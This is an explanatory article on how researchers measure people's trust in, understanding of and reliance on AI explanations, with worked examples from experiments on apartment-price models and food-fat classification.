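# How people respond to AI explanations: what experiments, interviews and mixed-method studies can and cannot show

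## Explanations, trust, understanding and decision quality: what is studied and how

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests explanations of AI systems' answers. An explanation here means anything a system shows about why its answer is right or how it reached it, such as a list of the inputs that most affected the answer, similar past cases, a heat map over a photograph, or the supporting text in a chatbot's reply. Developers add explanations hoping that people will trust the system, understand it better or make better decisions with it. These outcomes depend on the people as much as on the software, so researchers study them with methods from psychology and the social sciences, mainly controlled experiments, surveys and interviews.

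### Four things to measure

A programmer might be reviewing a colleague's change before it goes into a product. An AI reviewer has marked one line as a bug, and it shows the code that triggered the warning and two sentences of reasons. After reading them, she must either send the change back or approve it.

When a programmer checks code with an AI reviewer, her trust is her attitude towards the tool, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Her understanding is her grasp of how the tool works, for instance whether she could predict what it would flag next. Her reliance is a behaviour, namely whether her final verdict follows the tool's. Decision quality is whether her verdict is right, which her colleagues can check later by finding out whether the line contains a bug.

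Someone short of time may distrust an AI tool and follow it anyway. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people follow an AI in the right cases.

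Older papers obscure the difference between trust and reliance by calling both "trust". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that they used the word for both self-reported trust, measured by questionnaire, and "observed" trust, the rate at which people agree with the system. Observed trust is a measure of reliance. Two papers can therefore both report that explanations raised trust even if one measured how people felt and the other measured what they did.

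Studies similarly distinguish self-rated understanding from tested understanding. To measure self-rated understanding, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". The most common test of understanding is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and predict the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In other tests, participants say which inputs the system uses, how its answer would change if one input rose, or what someone would have to change to get a different answer. All of these tests are proxy tasks, meaning artificial tasks that stand in for the real decision. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recommends such tests over ratings because they are less subjective and easier to compare across studies. However, Rong and colleagues, drawing on the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, caution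 that predicting a model's output is a fair test only when the model is simple enough for a person to work through.

### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It counts agreement the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-written analysis in decision tasks, separates these cases with two rates. Overreliance is how often the person's decision matched the AI's when the AI was wrong, and underreliance is how often it differed when the AI was right.

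In an invented example, five programmers each label the same 20 code changes "bug" or "no bug". An AI reviewer is right on 15 and wrong on 5.

| Programmer | Follows the AI when it is right (of 15) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (of 5) | Agreement | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 1 | 70% | 20% | 13% | 17 (85%) |
| Ben | 13 | 5 | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13 (65%) |
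| Carla | 15 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15 (75%) |
| Dev | 9 | 5 | 70% | 100% | 40% | 9 (45%) |
| Elif | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 (25%) |

Ben agrees with the AI more often than Ana does but makes more than twice as many mistakes. Dev agrees with it exactly as often as Ana but gets barely half as many cases right. A study that reported only agreement would rank Ben above Ana and rate Ana and Dev the same.

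The arithmetic is short. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *O* for overreliance and *U* for underreliance. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one, so:

agreement = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)*O*

decision accuracy = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*)

Both lines have the same first term. Following a correct AI answer raises both agreement and accuracy, while following a wrong one raises agreement but lowers accuracy. At 100% agreement, the person's accuracy equals the AI's, as in Carla's case. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point and also shows how widely accuracy can vary at lower levels of agreement. In the example here, a person who agrees with the AI on 15 of the 20 cases could have an overall accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

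Ana gets 85% of the cases right, while the AI alone would get 75%. Schoeffer and colleagues call this complementarity, and it is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge of the final decision. Ana achieves it even though she doesn't rely on the AI perfectly. She accepts one of its wrong answers and rejects two of its right ones.

Elif has the best possible overreliance score, zero, because she rejects all advice, yet she is the worst decision-maker of the five. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found a milder form of this pattern in real data. In a study of judgments about art, the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. An explanation that lowers overreliance may only have made people more likely to reject advice, whether or not it is correct, and researchers need the underreliance rate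 to tell whether this happened.

The two rates still don't show whether people agreed with the AI because of its advice. If the programmer had already spotted the bug before she saw the warning, her agreement would not show whether she relies on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases in which the first human answer already matched the AI's. Researchers usually obtain that first answer through a two-step procedure, in which the participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It measures reliance more cleanly, but Schoeffer and colleagues argue that the situation differs somewhat from many real workplaces, where people are never asked for an independent first judgment. They add that people who have committed themselves to an answer may cling to it.

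### The designs

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to conditions so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. Some also preregister the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a between-subjects experiment each participant sees one condition, and in a within-subjects experiment each participant sees several. Rong and colleagues found that slightly over 55% of studies were between-subjects, about 30% were within-subjects and about 15% combined the two.

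The choice greatly affects how many participants a study needs. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested online whether a conversational guide helps people interpret explanation charts correctly. The researchers calculated that they needed about 53 people in each of six conditions, and they recruited 320. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment similar to the scene above, assumed an effect of the same size and aimed for the same 80% chance of detecting it. It needed 34 people in all, because each person worked under all three conditions and served as their own comparison. This within-subjects design is attractive when participants are scarce, as radiologists are, but what people learn in one condition can affect how they respond in the next. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people reason with explanations, left the version without explanations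 out of the second session because participants would have carried over what the explanations in the first had taught them.

A basic survey asks many people the same questions without assigning them to different conditions. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes one with 148 respondents. They looked at photographs of well-known animals with heat maps marking what an image classifier had supposedly relied on, and picked up to two of the best maps for each photograph. One method scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the other two. These scores rank the respondents' preferences, but they do not show that the preferred maps helped anyone predict or correct the classifier.

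Interviews let researchers ask people why they respond to explanations as they do. Most interviews in this field are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares a list of questions but departs from it when an answer deserves a follow-up. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), researchers held 20 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes and asked, among other things, whether explanations mattered more for some work tasks than for others. Researchers commonly analyse interviews thematically, labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. Twenty interviews can reveal reasons that no questionnaire writer had thought of, but they cannot show how common those reasons are.

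Workshops bring several people together to discuss, sketch or rework a design. They suit the early stage of a project, when nobody yet knows what the explanation should contain. Participants react to one another as well as to the material. This produces ideas but makes it hard to tell one person's view from the group's.

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they do a task, though talking may change how they do it. In *CoAX*, participants predicted an AI's output for each case, and in the sessions with explanations they then predicted it again with the explanation in view. Afterwards they saw the AI's actual output. A log of right and wrong predictions would have shown whether the explanation helped, but the researchers also learned from the commentary which strategies participants used to make their predictions.

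In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people work with a tool in a realistic setting and questions them as they go. This shows habits that people forget to mention in an interview, such as skipping the explanation altogether. Open-ended written feedback is far cheaper to collect. Hundreds of people can comment in their own words in a text box at the end of an experiment or survey, but their answers tend to be short, and researchers cannot ask what they meant.

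A mixed-method design combines numerical and non-numerical data, collected in sequence or in parallel. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), for example, covers a proposed system that would analyse patients' online reviews and explain its analysis. Survey respondents rated the system's usefulness and their trust in it on scales, and wrote about what would help or hinder them in adopting it. The researchers then interviewed experts to add depth to the survey findings. Because the system was a proposal, the ratings record what people expected of it.

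### Validity, and three levels of evaluation

Researchers judge all these designs by three kinds of validity. The first, internal validity, is whether a study can show that one thing caused another. If a company turns on AI explanations in March and its programmers miss fewer bugs in April, the explanations may have caused the improvement, or the company may have hired better programmers. Random assignment addresses this problem.

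The reliance literature is weak on external validity, which is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and systems. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), and 7 used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who earns a few dollars for judging fictitious loan applications risks nothing by following bad advice.

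A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is said to measure. An agreement rate labelled "trust" lacks construct validity, even in a carefully randomised experiment, and so does a satisfaction score presented as evidence of understanding.

No single study does well on all three at an affordable cost. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known classification of the trade-offs, which has three levels. Stefanowski still uses it to organise the field in 2026.

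- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts experts on the real task. If a system is for doctors who diagnose a particular disease, doctors diagnose with it, perhaps on a shortened version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding comparison as well: how much do explanations written by people help others with the same task? This level gives the strongest evidence of success and costs the most, because experts' time is expensive.
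- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives simplified tasks to lay people. The task should "maintain the essence of the target application", and forward simulation is one of their examples. Another is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and experimenters can control things like time pressure that vary freely in a clinic.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers compute a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this suits methods that are still immature, cases where experiments on people would be unethical, and types of model that human studies have already validated.

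The last of those conditions matters because a computed score is only as useful as the evidence linking it to what people can do with the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed finding such links among the field's open problems. Nine years later, Stefanowski reports that evaluation without people still dominates. He also cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed important features. He warns that an explanation can have high fidelity, meaning that its predictions closely match the model's, and still be incorrect.

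### How often researchers use each design

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent count of methods. They searched eight academic databases and found 100 articles that reported 121 user studies. Of these studies, 65 were quantitative (46 experiments and 19 surveys), 20 were qualitative, and 36 mixed the two. Almost half therefore collected qualitative data, more than the field's reputation for online experiments would suggest.

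Only one of the 121 studies in the survey was a field experiment, in which people used the system in their own lives for four days. Sample sizes ranged from 3 to 680, and 81 studies had fewer than 100 participants. A small sample is not a flaw in an interview study, but a between-subjects experiment with few participants can often detect only large effects. By the calculation in *Explanation Navigator*, 100 people would be too few to fill two of its six conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran their last search in January 2024, so the counts leave out nearly three years of work, during which chatbots' written explanations became part of many people's daily lives.

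Their survey included only studies with real users, so it can't show how many XAI papers involve users at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints, and found 18,254 English-language papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase for testing with people, such as "human experiment" or "user feedback", in the title or abstract. Three raters scored each of the 253 papers, and the team set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some evaluation with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

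The figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The search paired words such as "user" and "human" with words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but it did not include "user study", a phrase many researchers use for this kind of work. A paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" but used none of the listed phrases would have counted among the 99%. The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues think broad testing with people is probably unnecessary. They argue, however, that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

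The error may be even larger, at least for the leading venues. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) of 300 papers from top AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. The two samples differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. By both counts, though, most papers that propose an explanation method don't test whether it explains anything to users.

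Some of the 128 papers that did involve people offer little more evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students in place of pilots, doctors or security analysts. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the papers, participants only answered yes or no when asked whether they thought the output was explainable, or chose between the new method and a rival explanation with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

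## A randomised experiment on apartment prices and visible models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people who can see how a model works follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as developers often assume. They first posted their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in 2018 and published the final version in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Their model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Anyone who sees all the coefficients has a complete and accurate explanation of the model's predictions. Few explanations of modern AI systems are that good, so if explanations help people at all, they should help here.

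### Five groups and one set of predictions

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. The screen listed eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For the first experiment the researchers recruited 1,250 crowd workers in the United States through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had the help of a model:

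| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses two features | 248 people | 247 people |
| Model uses eight features | 247 people | 256 people |

Researchers call this a 2 × 2 design because it combines two factors with two settings each. The two-feature model used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, the best predictors of price. Participants who weren't shown the coefficients could see which features the model used but not how it weighted them. The remaining 252 participants had no model and served as a baseline for judging whether a model helps.

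A model with eight features would normally make different predictions from a model with two, so people might follow one more closely just because its predictions looked more plausible. To avoid this, the researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, rounded every displayed prediction to the nearest $100,000, and picked typical apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. For those apartments, all four groups saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed.

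Random assignment makes someone who knows the Manhattan property market equally likely to land in any group. With about 250 people in each group, such differences between people roughly cancel out. If the groups differ in behaviour by more than chance would produce, the presentation must be the cause.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each after estimating it. They then worked through twelve test apartments without learning the actual prices. For each one, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves, rating their confidence at every step. Guessing the prediction is a proxy task, while estimating the price is closer to what a buyer does.

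For the last two test apartments, the researchers used homes with too many bathrooms, because both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. They invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and all four groups saw a predicted price of $1.5 million for it. The researchers always showed these two last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

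### The measures, worked through for one apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained the two-feature formula in the instructions for participants who would see its coefficients. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. One of the typical test apartments had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. Its predicted price is $350,000 + $1,080,000 − $260,000 = $1,170,000, or $1.2 million after rounding. The apartment sold for $1.25 million.

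Write *m* for the displayed prediction, *g* for the participant's guess of that prediction, *e* for the participant's own estimate of the price, and *p* for the actual price. Then:

simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *e*|

prediction error = |*p* − *e*|

Simulation error measures understanding of the model, deviation measures reliance on it, and prediction error measures decision quality. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and then estimates the price at $1.3 million. Her simulation error and deviation are both $100,000. If the apartment sold for $1.25 million, her prediction error is $50,000.

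Like agreement, a small deviation doesn't prove reliance. For their third experiment, the researchers therefore turned to the two-step procedure and calculated weight of advice, a measure from older research on how people take advice. If *e*₁ is the first estimate and *e*₂ the final one:

weight of advice = (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / (*m* − *e*₁)

The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it fully and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway. If our participant started at $1.6 million and ended at $1.3 million, she moved three quarters of the way to the model's $1.2 million, so her weight of advice is 0.75. If she started at $1.3 million and stayed there, her weight of advice is 0. Her deviation is $100,000 in both cases.

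Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the absolute values of the numerator and the denominator, which discards the direction of the change. Someone who responded to the advice by raising their estimate from $1.6 million to $1.9 million would also score 0.75. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and the researchers left those cases out.

### Results of the first experiment

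Before collecting data, the researchers registered three hypotheses on the website AsPredicted. They expected participants to simulate the visible two-feature model best. They also expected people to follow this model more closely than the hidden eight-feature model on typical apartments. For unusual apartments, they predicted only that the groups would differ, because understanding a model could either help people catch its mistakes or make them more inclined to follow it. They suspected that visible coefficients would help people catch mistakes.

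The results supported the simulation hypothesis. Simulation error was lowest for the visible two-feature model and highest for the visible eight-feature model. The gap was $129,000, which is large given that the average apartment sold for $1.2 million. Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the model's output when there were two of them, but people who saw eight did worse than people who saw none.

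The experiment did not support the hypothesis about reliance. On typical apartments, participants deviated about as much from the visible two-feature model as from the hidden eight-feature model (*p* = 0.5, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect). The presentation may still have had an effect. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

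Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates. On typical apartments, participants with a model did better than the baseline group but worse than the model itself. How the researchers presented the model hardly mattered. The average prediction errors of the four groups were within $16,000 of one another, about 1% of the average price.

On the invented three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (*p* = 0.003). The average estimate in the visible two-feature group was $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's figure. The effect was small, and it matters mainly because it is the opposite of what developers hope for. The variance table in the paper's appendix implies that visible coefficients reduced the average deviation by roughly $37,000 and accounted for less than 1% of the variation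 between participants.

The real two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, and the two models overpriced it by about $540,000 and $450,000. The groups' deviations did not differ significantly for this apartment, but having either model made participants' estimates worse than the baseline group's.

The invented apartment has no actual price, so the researchers could measure only how far people's estimates were from the prediction. They are confident, with good reason, that the prediction was too high. But a participant could give a low estimate without having noticed the bathrooms.

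### Why the hypotheses came first

An experiment like this allows many comparisons between groups, apartments and measures. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if there are no real differences. Researchers who settle on a hypothesis after seeing the data can mistake one of these chance results for a discovery and report it as one. A preregistration lets readers check which comparisons the researchers chose in advance. Researchers can still explore the data in other ways, but what they find then needs to be tested on new participants.

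The appendix to the apartment paper shows why registering a hypothesis matters. The registered comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, showed no significant difference in reliance in any of the first three experiments. Comparing all participants who saw coefficients with all who did not does show differences, but in opposite directions. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients followed the model less closely on typical apartments (*p* = 0.016). In the third, they followed it more closely (*p* = 0.041) and gave its advice more weight (*p* = 0.001). Without a registered hypothesis, a team that had run only one of these experiments could have published the conclusion that visible coefficients reduce reliance or that they increase it, depending on which experiment it ran.

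Several findings in the paper were not preregistered:

- **Confidence.** In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not follow it more closely. The difference shrank in the second experiment from 0.23 to 0.07 standard deviations and was no longer significant.
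- **The visible eight-feature model.** After looking at the graphs, the researchers compared this group with the other three. In both of the first two experiments, its members were the worst at simulating the model, followed it least on typical apartments and made the least accurate estimates.
- **Errors on the two-bathroom apartment.** People who saw coefficients made larger errors on it than people who did not.

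The accuracy results in general fall in between, because the researchers had registered a plan to analyse prediction errors but had not predicted which group would do best.

### The search for a reason

New York prices are so high that participants from elsewhere may not have known whether $1.5 million was absurd. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them near the American median. This time they registered the prediction that visible coefficients would make large errors harder to correct. The results matched those of the first experiment. For the invented apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, the group that saw the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $146,000 on average. The gap between the groups with visible and hidden coefficients was roughly $7,000, proportionally larger than in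 the first experiment.

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, measured weight of advice. In a small trial run, participants had given a first estimate just before seeing each prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates that were already close to the predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. The researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning a model. Average weight of advice ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across the four versions of the model, with no significant difference in the registered comparison. Relabelling the hidden eight-feature model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

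This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's large errors as well as everyone else did. The researchers suggested two reasons why the earlier effect might have disappeared. One was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from noticing that an apartment is unusual, but these participants had studied each apartment before the coefficients appeared. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's guess of the model's prediction, and people who knew the formula had guessed high. In the third, it was their own earlier estimate of the price.

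For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model, and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. They randomly assigned whether each participant saw the model's coefficients and whether they saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They tested two such apartments, the invented one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than those who didn't (*p* < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, this difference was no longer significant. The warning also led people to depart further from the model's prices overall.

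Anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole reason, since the effect reappeared when nobody had made a guess. The evidence for information overload is stronger but still incomplete. The researchers tested the difference between visible and hidden coefficients separately with and without the warning, but did not report a direct test of whether the warning reduced that difference. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the evidence of a reduction is weak, because people with visible coefficients still tended to stay closer to the model (*p* = 0.101). In both of the first two experiments, the group that saw only two coefficients also had the average estimate closest to the model's wrong price for the invented apartment. If the amount of information were all that mattered, the eight-feature display should have done the most harm there.

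Perhaps those participants were persuaded rather than overloaded. Someone who has just read that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may accept $1.5 million as a sensible result of the formula. A warning to take the odd layout into account would help that person too, so the fourth experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What the results apply to

The experiments give strong causal evidence about people like these doing this task. In three of the four, people who saw the coefficients corrected a large error less than people who did not, and each time the researchers recruited new participants and assigned them at random. It is safer to attribute the effect to the presentation as a whole than to any one part of it. For instance, people with the two-feature model knew six things about each apartment that the model ignored, and some may have distrusted it for that reason. The eight-feature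 model had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which statisticians would understand but participants may have taken for a mistake.

The large errors also all involved apartments with too many bathrooms, and the same invented apartment appeared in all four experiments. The experiments did not test errors that a model's coefficients would make easier to spot, such as predicting a higher price for a longer walk to the subway.

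The data also don't show what participants were thinking. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded prices and confidence ratings, and they recommend interviews and think-aloud sessions to find out why people behaved as they did. They also say that professionals might respond differently. An estate agent might immediately notice a third bathroom in a tiny apartment, with or without the coefficients. The researchers suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask for a first estimate before showing the model, and hide its workings until someone asks for them. In the fourth experiment, they knew which apartments were unusual because they had invented them, but a real system would have to detect such cases itself.

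### Paying people to be right

Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, regardless of how accurate they were. People with more to lose might check a model's predictions more carefully. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of incentives and overreliance, describes the effect of incentives on people who make decisions with AI as largely unexplored.

The most direct recent evidence concerns AI answers rather than explanations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, four of them preregistered, with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the last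 three experiments, they randomised whether people had AI advice and whether they were paid for accuracy. Those paid for accuracy gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Experiment | AI advice, no accuracy pay | AI advice, accuracy pay | No AI, no accuracy pay | No AI, accuracy pay |
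|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (advice on request) | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 3 (advice on request, payment reminders) | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 4 (advice shown automatically) | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

When participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, paying them for accuracy made them ask for it less often, on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. In Study 4, everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, and paying for accuracy still doubled the share of correct answers. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, this meant that more people had overruled it. Two of the 18 recorded AI answers contained an answer the researchers accepted, so a person who copied every suggestion would have scored roughly 11%. The groups not paid for accuracy scored about that or less.

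Payment reduced the damage, but paid participants with AI advice still did much worse than people without AI. These accuracy results were exploratory. Marcoccia and colleagues had instead preregistered the prediction that payment would make people decline to answer more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the prediction about AI advice.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found less benefit from paying for accuracy. A bonus did not significantly raise the accuracy of people rating cases with or without AI assistance, and it did not reduce their overreliance on the AI. The bonuses in the film experiments were at most 60 cents per person, and nobody's job or reputation was at risk. Researchers would have to add payment for accuracy to the apartment experiment as a third factor to find out whether higher stakes would help people who can see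 a model's coefficients catch its mistakes.

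## One set of explanations tested with two tasks and a think-aloud study

In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output did not estimate prices noticeably better than others who had a model. Researchers still often use such predictions as a proxy task because they are quick to collect and easy to score. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the results carry over to actual decisions. They showed two kinds of explanation to one group, who guessed an AI's answers, and the same two kinds to another group, who made their own decisions with the AI's help. A third, much smaller group thought aloud while deciding.

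### The same meals, two tasks

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could choose when it would be wrong, which was on a quarter of the plates.

The AI's explanations were either example-based, with photographs of four other plates it had supposedly classed as similar, or ingredient-based, with a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the photographs "inductive", because people have to work out a pattern from individual cases, and the lists "deductive", because they start from general facts about ingredients. An attentive participant could spot the AI's mistakes from either kind of explanation. For example, one set of photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for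 sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and one list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the guessing task, participants saw the plate, its actual fat content and the explanation, and then predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 183, after dropping those who failed simple checks such as naming the colour of the sky. In the decision task, participants had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people analysed, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation, so the comparison between the two kinds is within-subjects.

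| | Example-based | Ingredient-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing task (183 people)** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Chose this AI as the one they trusted more | 58% | 42% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Correct guesses when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Decision task (65 people)** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
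| Chose this AI as the one they trusted more | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers trusted and preferred the AI that showed examples, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. Yet when the AI was wrong, the people making their own decisions were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with ingredients (*p* = 0.01). There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in these cases matched the AI's, which makes overreliance 37% with examples and 52% with ingredients. Underreliance did not differ significantly (22% with examples and 19% with ingredients).

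This difference barely shows in overall accuracy, which was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients when we weight the rates by how often the AI was right. If the rates stayed the same, examples would lead to better decisions overall only when the AI's accuracy was below about 83%. Above that, there would be fewer errors to catch, so the small and uncertain advantage of ingredient lists on correct recommendations would outweigh the advantage of examples on incorrect ones.

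The decision experiment showed no sign of complementarity. People with explanations made 74% of their decisions correctly, while the AI alone would have managed 75%. People without any AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, and those who saw recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations significantly improved on recommendations alone (*p* = 0.02), but their test treated all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent, although each person gave 24 of them. That makes the benefit look more certain than it is, especially with 19 people in one of the groups. The test of the two explanation formats on the AI's errors does not have this problem, because it compared each person with themselves.

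### What guessing leaves out

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much attention each task demands. Participants had to study the explanation to make a sensible guess at the AI's answer, but they could decide about a meal by simply accepting the recommendation. In the guessing task, they rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, and 61% said the AI with the lists took more thought. The researchers suspect that this effort led people to favour the easier format. When deciding about meals, people may have skipped the reasoning, followed the AI, and taken its list of ingredients as a sign of competence.

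This account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The researchers recruited for each task separately and did not randomly assign people between the two. The tasks also differed in more than the question participants answered. Participants in the guessing task knew the true fat content and earned $2, while those in the decision task saw a recommendation and earned $5. Any of these differences might have affected how much they trusted the AI. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Chance is therefore an unlikely cause of the reversal, but the other differences between the tasks could still explain it.

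Whatever its cause, the reversal shows that ratings collected during a proxy task may not hold when people use the system. The guessing scores also gave no reason to expect the 15-point gap in people's ability to overrule the AI, since they were identical for the two formats overall and nearly identical on the plates with wrong explanations.

The scores were also low, averaging 64%. Participants knew the actual fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. Many were probably trying to use the explanations but misreading them. That is useful to know about the explanations, but it doesn't show whether people can use them to judge a meal.

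Participants in the guessing task rated examples more favorably, and examples happened to be the better format for catching errors. Participants in the more realistic task favored ingredients, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the worse one. A realistic task therefore doesn't make ratings a safe substitute for measuring decisions.

### Ratings and what people do

The evidence against using ratings in this way comes only from the decision task, in which the same 65 people used and rated both formats. On average, they put more trust in the ingredient lists, the format that left them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. They also called the lists more helpful, by 68% to 32%. However, Buçinca and colleagues compared averages and did not report whether the people who most favoured the lists were also those who relied on them too much.

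Ratings and performance sometimes rose together. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made somewhat better decisions.

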